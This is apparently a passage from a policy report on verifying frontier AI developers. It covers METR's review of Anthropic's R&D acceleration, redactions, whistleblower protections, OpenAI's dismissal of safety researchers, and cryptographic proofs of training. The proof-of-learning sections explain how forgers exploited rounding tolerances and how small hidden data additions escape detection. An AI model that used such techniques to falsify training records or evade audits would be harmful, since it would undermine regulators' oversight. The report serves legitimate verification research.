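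People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR experiment from spring 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown may be out of date, but there is less reason to think programmers have become better at estimating their own speed. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR was sceptical of those numbers.

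Anthropic's earlier figures had drawn similar criticism. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question the company had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering. METR (2026) had also found problems with the wording of the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect of coding agents without using opinion polls. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes wordier code. Others at METR disagree with him.

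### Measurements and judgements

METR reached its own conclusions, but nearly all the numbers behind them came from Anthropic.

| Conclusion | What Anthropic supplied | What METR contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The index is rising 1.9 times as fast | Test scores and index values | An estimate that includes the unreleased models |
| Growth in training compute isn't the cause | Compute figures | Analysis of whether growth had sped up |
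| AI caused most of the acceleration | Staff polls, code counts, spending on agents, internal analyses | About 15 interviews and a judgement of the causes |
| Nothing will clearly hold progress back in the next 12 months | Data on methods, compute and training data | A judgement in which METR has little confidence, because its understanding changed several times |

METR's public summary of its access lists data, documents and interviews, but no tests that METR itself ran on Models 2, 3 and 4. If Anthropic's software had scored those models too high, METR might not have noticed. An honest error in a widely used spreadsheet would be easier to miss than deliberate fraud. Fraud seems unlikely, because Anthropic would have had to invent consistent test scores, compute figures and code counts, and hope that nobody contradicted them in an interview.

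The investigation doesn't show that Models 2, 3 and 4 were Anthropic's only recent unreleased models. METR set out to measure development speed, and checking whether the list was complete would have required a compute reconciliation.

### A public report and a private one

METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version put the speed-up at just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

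The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because it hid how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about whether it was above or below 2. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

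The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' findings. She said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to thezvi.

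A regulator could repeat this check with any developer. It would need only the public and private versions of the same report and someone to look for places where the public version is worded more confidently.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed list of data METR had seen and, according to thezvi, the analysis of what might slow progress. OpenAI later gave its evaluators similar terms.

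In place of the redacted evidence, METR published a table of the important items it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. NDTV mentions disagreements within METR's team. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where informed people disagreed, and METR wrote that they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

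Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

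This is a good reason to withhold a training method. It is a weaker reason to withhold a number that measures only how well a method worked, although rivals could still use that number to decide which line of research to try. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were of each kind. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to appear fast to investors and safe to everyone else.

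McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its scaling policy. That report could restore some of the missing evidence, but it would come from the same data and staff, so agreement with METR wouldn't be independent confirmation.

### What legal powers would have added

A regulator with the power to run tests could have measured the unreleased models directly, for example by writing 200 new questions at a difficulty halfway between Models 2 and 4 and giving them to both models on Anthropic's premises. With the invented values used above (a k of 0.2 and a gap of 7 points), the models should score about 33% and 67%. If progress had gone back to its old speed and the gap were only 3.5 points, the scores should be about 41% and 59%. Chance would typically move the difference between the two scores by about 5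 percentage points, so 200 questions would be enough to tell a 34-point difference from an 18-point one. The regulator should repeat the test with several kinds of task, including messy ones that experts grade by hand, because Model 4 might be unusually good at one kind.

The cause of the acceleration would be harder to establish. A regulator could ask Anthropic to run an experiment like METR's in 2025, but with a year-old model as the comparison so that nobody had to work without AI. The experiment would randomly assign researchers the old model or the newest one for each task. The results would be better evidence than a Slack poll, although Anthropic would lose some working time and short tasks might not reflect how AI affects a six-month project.

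Legal powers would also have helped with the data Anthropic refused to hand over and the subjects it kept out of the interviews. A regulator could choose the interviewees and get compute figures from Anthropic's cloud providers to compare with the company's own. It could also demand the same measurements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind without needing an invitation.

As with the reports on OpenAI, officials could read the full 100 pages in confidence and judge whether the hidden evidence supports the public conclusions. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena may be the quickest way to get officials access, given the gaps in California and European Union law.

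Any authority that acts should first order Anthropic to keep the weights of Models 2, 3 and 4 and the software used to score them, because nobody will be able to repeat the measurements without those.

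## Reports from employees

METR and Anthropic agreed beforehand on what their interviews would cover. An employee who contacts a regulator directly, by contrast, can raise something no inspector thought to ask about, such as a model missing from the company's list. Employees may also know that the company left an alarming test result out of a report, or that a manager softened the report's wording before sending it. An inspector can find these things in records too, but first has to know which records to ask for.

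### Who would know

Many employees may know about a hidden training run, because it needs researchers to design it, engineers to keep thousands of chips working and someone in finance to pay for the computing. Far fewer may know about an omitted test, perhaps only those who ran it. The best witnesses to an edited report are the people who wrote the first draft and the lawyers and communications staff who commented on it.

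A company can limit how many employees know about a hidden model by telling each team only what it needs for its work. Engineers might see a job with a code name and never learn how good the resulting model was. Suppose each person who knows about the model has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%, and it is lower if managers chose those 20 for their loyalty.

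Dividing information among employees slows research but protects secrets from spies and rivals. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, control access to models and guard against insider threats. Stricter access controls would reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, but they would also create a list of everyone with access to each model, which an inspector could use to choose whom to interview.

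### Which reports the law protects

The table compares California's SB 53 and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, both in force, with a bill before the US Congress.

| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
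| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal AI law, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or a security flaw that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, the US Attorney General, law enforcement, Congress and some supervisors |
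| After retaliation | The employee can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees | National courts decide, and the employer has to prove it had another reason | The employee complains to the Labor Department and can win the job back with double back pay |

SB 53's definition of a protected employee is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. An engineer who noticed an unlisted training run might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 does help employees prove retaliation. Once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also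 run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool through which people who work with AI developers can report breaches anonymously, in any official EU language. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to such reports, and the Directive's protection against retaliation has covered them since 2 August 2026. An employee in San Francisco can use the tool, but the Directive works through EU members' national laws, so it probably wouldn't help if an American employer fired them. This is a serious limitation because the leading American developers do much of their research in the United States.

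The American bill would fill much of this gap. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Modern Action says the bill also covers reports made inside the company. PolicyRisk adds that employers could not make staff waive these rights or force them into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill.

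Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, so a new version would need their support.

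### Dangerous but lawful capabilities

An employee may learn of a capability that is dangerous but breaks no law. The American bill covers some of these cases, because its definition of an "AI violation" includes failing to respond to a serious danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees need only act in good faith and don't have to prove that anyone broke the law. If a company found that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen and did nothing, an employee could report it. But if the company locked the model away and told nobody, the employee might have no protection, because the company would have responded to the danger.

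SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law, but only if they could lead to a catastrophe as the act defines it. In Europe, it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to models used only internally. The EU Whistleblower Directive partly makes up for this uncertainty by protecting people who reasonably believed that the breach they reported fell within the Directive's scope.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who reports only that the company has a much better model than the public knows about. A regulator could change that by demanding a complete list of models under a law that punishes false answers. Leaving a model off the list would then be a violation that an employee could report. The Commission could do this now if the courts accept that it may ask about unreleased models.

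### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI's agreements for departing staff included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign. OpenAI relented after the press reported the terms.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks the employees feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board,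 to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

OpenAI had also fired two researchers that spring for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details.

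### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

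Both men link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni denies sharing company secrets.

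Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, her joint letter with Korbak and Balesni, says she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. It also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three safety researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company said the breach of trust also went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

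*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes what led OpenAI to dismiss three researchers. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three deny that they were The Information's source. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

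Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets, but it conducted the investigation itself and gave the three no written explanation.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from reporting, whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to CNBC (2026). If such fear halved each employee's 1% chance of reporting in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 200 people would report a hidden model would fall from 87% to 63%. Twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

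Whistleblower law might not have helped the three employees much, even if their account is correct. OpenAI's own policy lets staff go to regulators, police and legislators without telling the company, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026). But METR is a private organisation, and neither SB 53 nor the American bill lists outside evaluators among those staff may report to. Balesni might have a better claim based on the concerns he raised inside OpenAI about models that people can't monitor, though he would have to show that these concerns contributed to his dismissal.

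Written rules on contact with evaluators would prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except on subjects such as model architectures. A regulator could require every developer with embedded evaluators to publish similar rules, including rules on which messaging apps staff may use.

### Handling a report

Suppose an employee wants to tell a regulator that a model called Heron is missing from the developer's list. The employee needs a way to make contact that leaves no trace on company equipment and, given the phone checks at OpenAI, preferably none on a personal phone. An encrypted website could give the employee a code to memorise and use when returning to answer questions. The regulator's first reply should advise against copying files, because download logs could identify the employee and the regulator can demand the files itself.

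An official should then ask what the employee saw in person, what colleagues said and what the employee inferred. Dates, file names and numbers are especially useful because the regulator can compare them with records. Suppose the employee saw Heron training for 30 days on about 20,000 chips. With the same chips and utilisation as in the earlier compute reconciliation, this comes to:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

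The inspector can look for a run of that size in the job logs and the cloud provider's bills. If the cluster had only 10²⁴ FLOP of unexplained computing that month, either the employee was wrong about the size or the developer recorded the run as something else.

If an employee reported a job called Heron and an inspector asked the company for "the Heron logs", the request would reveal that somebody had talked. If only eight people knew the name, the company would have eight suspects. The inspector could instead request the logs of every job that used more than 5,000 chips over a six-month period and find Heron among them. A regulator that already checks records at random every quarter could include this request in the next round, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

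A second employee's report adds little if both people heard about Heron in the same meeting.

The regulator also has to protect the company's secrets. It needs to know Heron's size, dates and test scores to show that the list was incomplete, but not the design of its network. Officials should tell the employee to leave out design details, and should restrict access to any they receive anyway. American trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity, so Congress should extend it to every disclosure that the whistleblower bill would protect.

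### Mistaken and malicious reports

Dividing information among employees makes honest mistakes more likely. An engineer who sees only a code name may report a checkpoint of a declared model as a new model, though checking the weights files will often show which it is. The European and American rules protect people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were wrong.

Someone might also invent a report to hurt a former employer or a competitor. Officials should ask about motives, but a resentful employee may still be telling the truth. It is more useful to check details that the person couldn't have guessed or altered, such as the start time of a job in a cloud provider's records. The regulator shouldn't name the company publicly until records support the report. The Directive also requires EU countries to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

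A lack of employee reports is only weak evidence that a company has no hidden model. In the earlier example, a company that told only 20 people about its model would have an 82% chance of going a year without a report.

### Shares and rewards

AI developers pay many employees partly in shares. Suppose an employee owns $3 million in shares and expects a report to reduce their value by 20%. The employee would expect to lose $600,000 by reporting, even if the company never learned who did it. Laws against retaliation can't compensate for that loss, because it doesn't come from retaliation.

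Some American laws reward whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, puts total recoveries since 1986 at about $85 billion, though this includes cases the government started itself.

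A 2010 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales provides better evidence that rewards matter. It covered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and these rewards are often available, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

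The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. An employee could earn a reward for revealing that a developer had exaggerated an unreleased model's capabilities to investors. The SEC has settled cases against two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI, according to The Legal 500. But the proposed whistleblower act offers no reward, so an employee who revealed that a developer had understated a model's capabilities would usually receive nothing unless the company had also defrauded investors or the government.

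A share of the fines under SB 53 wouldn't change this much. Even 30% of the maximum $1 million fine is only $300,000, half of what the employee in the example would lose. Legislators could offer a fixed reward from public funds instead. Large rewards would probably attract more weak reports, so the regulator should pay only after records confirm what the employee said.

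## Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained

An employee may tell a regulator that the company edited its training records after the fact. To check this, the regulator can use cryptography to test, with little computation, whether the files it receives are the ones that existed at the time. Researchers have also designed methods to show that a particular dataset and procedure produced a particular model, but they have tested these only on models much smaller than frontier models.

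### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprint in a cryptographic commitment comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the file is a one-line message or several terabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a checkpoint by publishing its hash, without revealing the weights.

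A developer should add a long random number to a short file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only a test score, for example, anyone could hash every possible score and see which one matched.

A training run produces many thousands of files, but the developer can cover them all with one deposit by using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every file, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left to deposit. To prove later that a file was one of a million, the developer has to supply only that file and about 20 hashes from the tree.

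Suppose a developer deposits a root at the end of each day of a 60-day run, covering that day's checkpoints, data and settings. If it decides in the third month to hide that it trained on a set of virology papers on day 12, it can't remove them from the record without changing that day's root. A record that was already false on day 12 would still pass, but the developer would have had to falsify it before knowing what inspectors would ask.

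*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that makes such a lie harder. Engineers submit their training jobs to a platform, which records and signs the hashes during training, so the engineers don't write the record themselves. This helps most if someone other than the developer runs the platform.

### Proof-of-learning

To find out whether a record was true when the developer deposited it, someone has to repeat at least part of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out a way to do this. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to catch hired workers who returned false results. The method works as follows:

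1. During training, the developer (the "prover") saves the weights at regular intervals. It also saves the order in which it used the data, hashes of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the weights.
2. The prover encrypts and signs this record, and can have it timestamped.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, as they should in a new model. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
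4. The verifier loads one of the saved checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next one with the same data and settings, and compares its weights with the prover's.
5. If the difference is within an agreed tolerance, the segment passes and the verifier tries another.

Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the segments where the weights changed most, because they expected forgeries to appear there. A developer that knew this rule could try to keep the changes in its false segments small. Choosing segments at random avoids that problem.

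### How many segments to check

Suppose a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier reruns *k* segments chosen at random. Each choice misses the false segments with probability 1 − s, so the chance of hitting at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Random checks | 10% of segments false | 1% false | 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 3% |
| 298 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

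Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues derived the same formula in *SciCheck* (2026) and found that it roughly matched their measurements. As with evaluation records, the developer has to make its deposit before the verifier chooses. In *SciCheck*'s design, the choice depends on a number that doesn't exist until after the deposit, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run, which keeps the cost manageable even for frontier models. The invented developer in the compute reconciliation declared a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it divided the run into 10,000 segments, 298 checks would repeat about 3% of the training. With the same chips and assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the checks would take about 745,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.5 million.

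Storage is a bigger problem. To resume training from a checkpoint, the verifier needs the weights and some running averages that the training software keeps, which might take 12 bytes per parameter. Each checkpoint of that developer's 200-billion-parameter model would then occupy 2.4 terabytes, and all 10,000 would occupy 24 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by having the developer deposit a root at the end of each pass through the data. The verifier immediately draws some segments from that pass, and the developer can delete the others. In their experiments this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A frontier developer may go through most of its data only once, so it would have to make deposits more than once per pass.

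Random checks are poor at finding a very small lie. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, the verifier has to rerun 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

### Why reruns don't match

An honest developer's segments won't match the verifier's exactly, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits, but they split each calculation among thousands of small processors, and different models of chip split it differently, which changes the order of the additions.

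These tiny differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues fully retrained a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The new model ended up about 95% as far from the original as two independently trained models are from each other. After a single step, the difference was about 0.1% of that distance. Software that forces the chip to work more predictably reduced the 95% to 57%, but it slowed training and made the classifier less accurate.

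A regulator therefore can't verify a training run by retraining the model and comparing hashes. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) puts it, "a hash mismatch proves nothing" in this case. The verifier has to rerun short segments of the training and accept small differences. It can measure the gap between its result and the developer's as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment. If a segment moved the weights by 10 units and the two results are 0.2 units apart, the gap is 2%, which would pass under a tolerance of 5%.

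### How forgers exploited the tolerance

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) formally defines a valid proof-of-learning record as one in which every recorded step is within a tolerance of what the training procedure would produce. A record can meet that definition even if nobody did the training it describes.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model, but in 2022 Zhang and colleagues produced a counterexample. They exploited the leeway the scheme gave in choosing starting weights and training data, and the test for random starting weights was too loose to stop them. Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had designed the original scheme, then reported further weaknesses in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Srivastava, Arora and Boneh write in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling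 Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that this line of work showed that forgers can exploit the allowance for rounding errors.

A stricter tolerance would make forgery harder but would reject more proofs from honest developers. The original goal of making forgery cost more than training is also too modest for a regulator. It is enough to stop a thief from claiming someone else's model, but a developer hiding a training run might be willing to pay more.

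### Proofs of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a method for a developer to show that a declared dataset produced its model. The method gives the verifier two new ways to test this claim, and is designed to work even if the developer is willing to spend heavily on a forgery. It partly solves a problem that Shavit had left open in his proposal for monitoring chips.

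One defense against forged training records is to take away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes, and uses the result to generate both. If it later changes even one document in the declared dataset, the data order changes completely and no longer fits the saved checkpoints. A forger therefore can't design convincing data after training.

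The other test works because a model briefly memorizes the data it has just trained on. Suppose a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.0 on text that the developer kept out of training, and 2.8 on the passages that the developer says came just before the checkpoint. The gap of 0.2 suggests that the model trained on those passages. The gap should be largest at the first checkpoint after them, and it will probably be missing if the developer invented the checkpoint. The verifier can test a small sample of passages at every checkpoint without retraining.

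Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The tests detected invented checkpoints, records that joined two different runs, and cases where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used. With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests took about 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any segments the verifier decides to rerun.

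Secret additions to the training data are much harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for passages it doesn't know about. Rerunning a segment of training reveals the extra data, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is a serious weakness for a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities, since a small set of documents might be enough to teach a model something the developer wants to hide.

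The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix the order of data that the model hasn't generated yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out the same limitation and lists proving that a model was not trained on certain data as a subject for further research. A proof that covered only pretraining would leave out an important part of the model's training.

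The verifier needs access to the data, the weights and the code, as well as chips that can run the model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment of training itself and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then pick a shorter segment between two of those checkpoints, and the two would repeat the process until the segment was short enough for the verifier to rerun on its own chips.

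### Repeating a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the need for a tolerance. The developer trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the result of every operation, so two chips will usually get the same number. When a result is close enough to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it differently, the developer records the direction, and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor can then get exactly the same weights, so the hashes match.

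The approach is "optimistic" because everyone assumes the training was honest unless somebody challenges it. An auditor who suspects fraud repeats the run and builds a Merkle tree of its own checkpoints. If its root differs from the developer's, the two sides search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, halving the range each time. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then reruns only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right.

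The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip when the researchers trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.8 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 numbers in each step, so a dishonest developer would gain little by manipulating the rounding directions.

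However, the auditor repeats the whole training run, which for a frontier model would mean borrowing or building a second frontier cluster. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many machines to future work, and every frontier run is spread over thousands of chips.

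*OVIG* (2026) reduces the auditor's work. A company that trains a model for a client commits to its record of the run, and a committee then reruns random parts. The company is paid only if every rerun part passes. Because the committee checks only a sample, the sampling arithmetic applies again. The scheme also needs a tolerance, which the client sets before training.

### Cheaper checks in 2026

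A verifier could save even more work if it could recognise a false record from statistics alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with summaries of how the weights changed at each step. The summaries were enough to detect some kinds of tampering, but not to tell honest training from a fabricated run that reused statistics from a real one. Only rerunning segments of the training caught those fabrications. The full method wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. It also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model once, mainly because the verifier trains its own model for comparison. The largest model tested had 500,000 parameters, so the results may not carry over to language models.

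*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the largest demonstration. Their software takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed chain of records, so that nobody can swap the weights unnoticed between updates. It also reruns about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. In their tests, it detected nearly every addition, removal or substitution of data large enough to harm the model.

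Liu and Sharma's largest model had 2 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as the hypothetical frontier model above, and they trained it on two chips. Training took up to 19% longer than normal, which is close to the 20% overhead that Shavit expected developers to resist. At that rate, a 60-day run would take about 11 days longer.

The signatures come from a program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program to make it hard to read, and they assume that the developer can't imitate it, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. That assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard they built for researchers, but it is much riskier when the developer is an AI company with skilled security engineers and a model it wants to hide. Secure chips might provide a firmer basis for the signatures.

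### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first commits to its weights and data. Software turns the training calculation into a very large set of equations, and the developer produces a short proof that the committed numbers satisfy them. If they don't, the proof will almost certainly fail the verifier's check. The verifier doesn't have to repeat any training or see the weights.

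The difficulty is how long the proof takes to produce. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced one for the training of an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. Proving one training step took 882 seconds according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), or 22 minutes for a step with 16 images according to Srivastava and colleagues. Checking the finished proof took about an eighth of a second.

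A frontier run is vastly larger. Take the invented model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text, and assume that the cost of a proof grows in proportion to the model and the data. Counting each small image generously as 1,000 tokens, the run amounts to about 1.9 billion steps of that size, on a model about 20,000 times as large:

(1.9 × 10⁹) × 20,000 × 882 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁶ seconds

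This is about a billion years on one machine like the one in the experiment, or 21,000 years on 50,000 of them.

Newer systems are much faster. Liu and Sharma cite one from 2025 that takes less than a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If it handles as much data in each update, 50,000 machines would need up to 24 years to prove the training run. It would have to be about 150 times faster to finish within the 60 days of the run. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but the largest proof of training in Liang and colleagues' comparison of earlier systems is still the one for 10 million parameters.

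Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving how well a finished model scores instead of how it was trained, although their system's name stands for a proof of training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit it.

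A regulator could use such a proof to check a perplexity figure like OpenAI's without visiting the company. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof covering 512 tokens takes 131 seconds to produce on one chip and under half a second to check. A million tokens would need almost 2,000 such proofs, which would take about three days to produce on one chip. These times are sums of measurements of separate parts of the calculation, so a complete system might be slower. The regulator would also need other evidence that the developer's staff were using the committed weights.

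### What a perfect proof would establish

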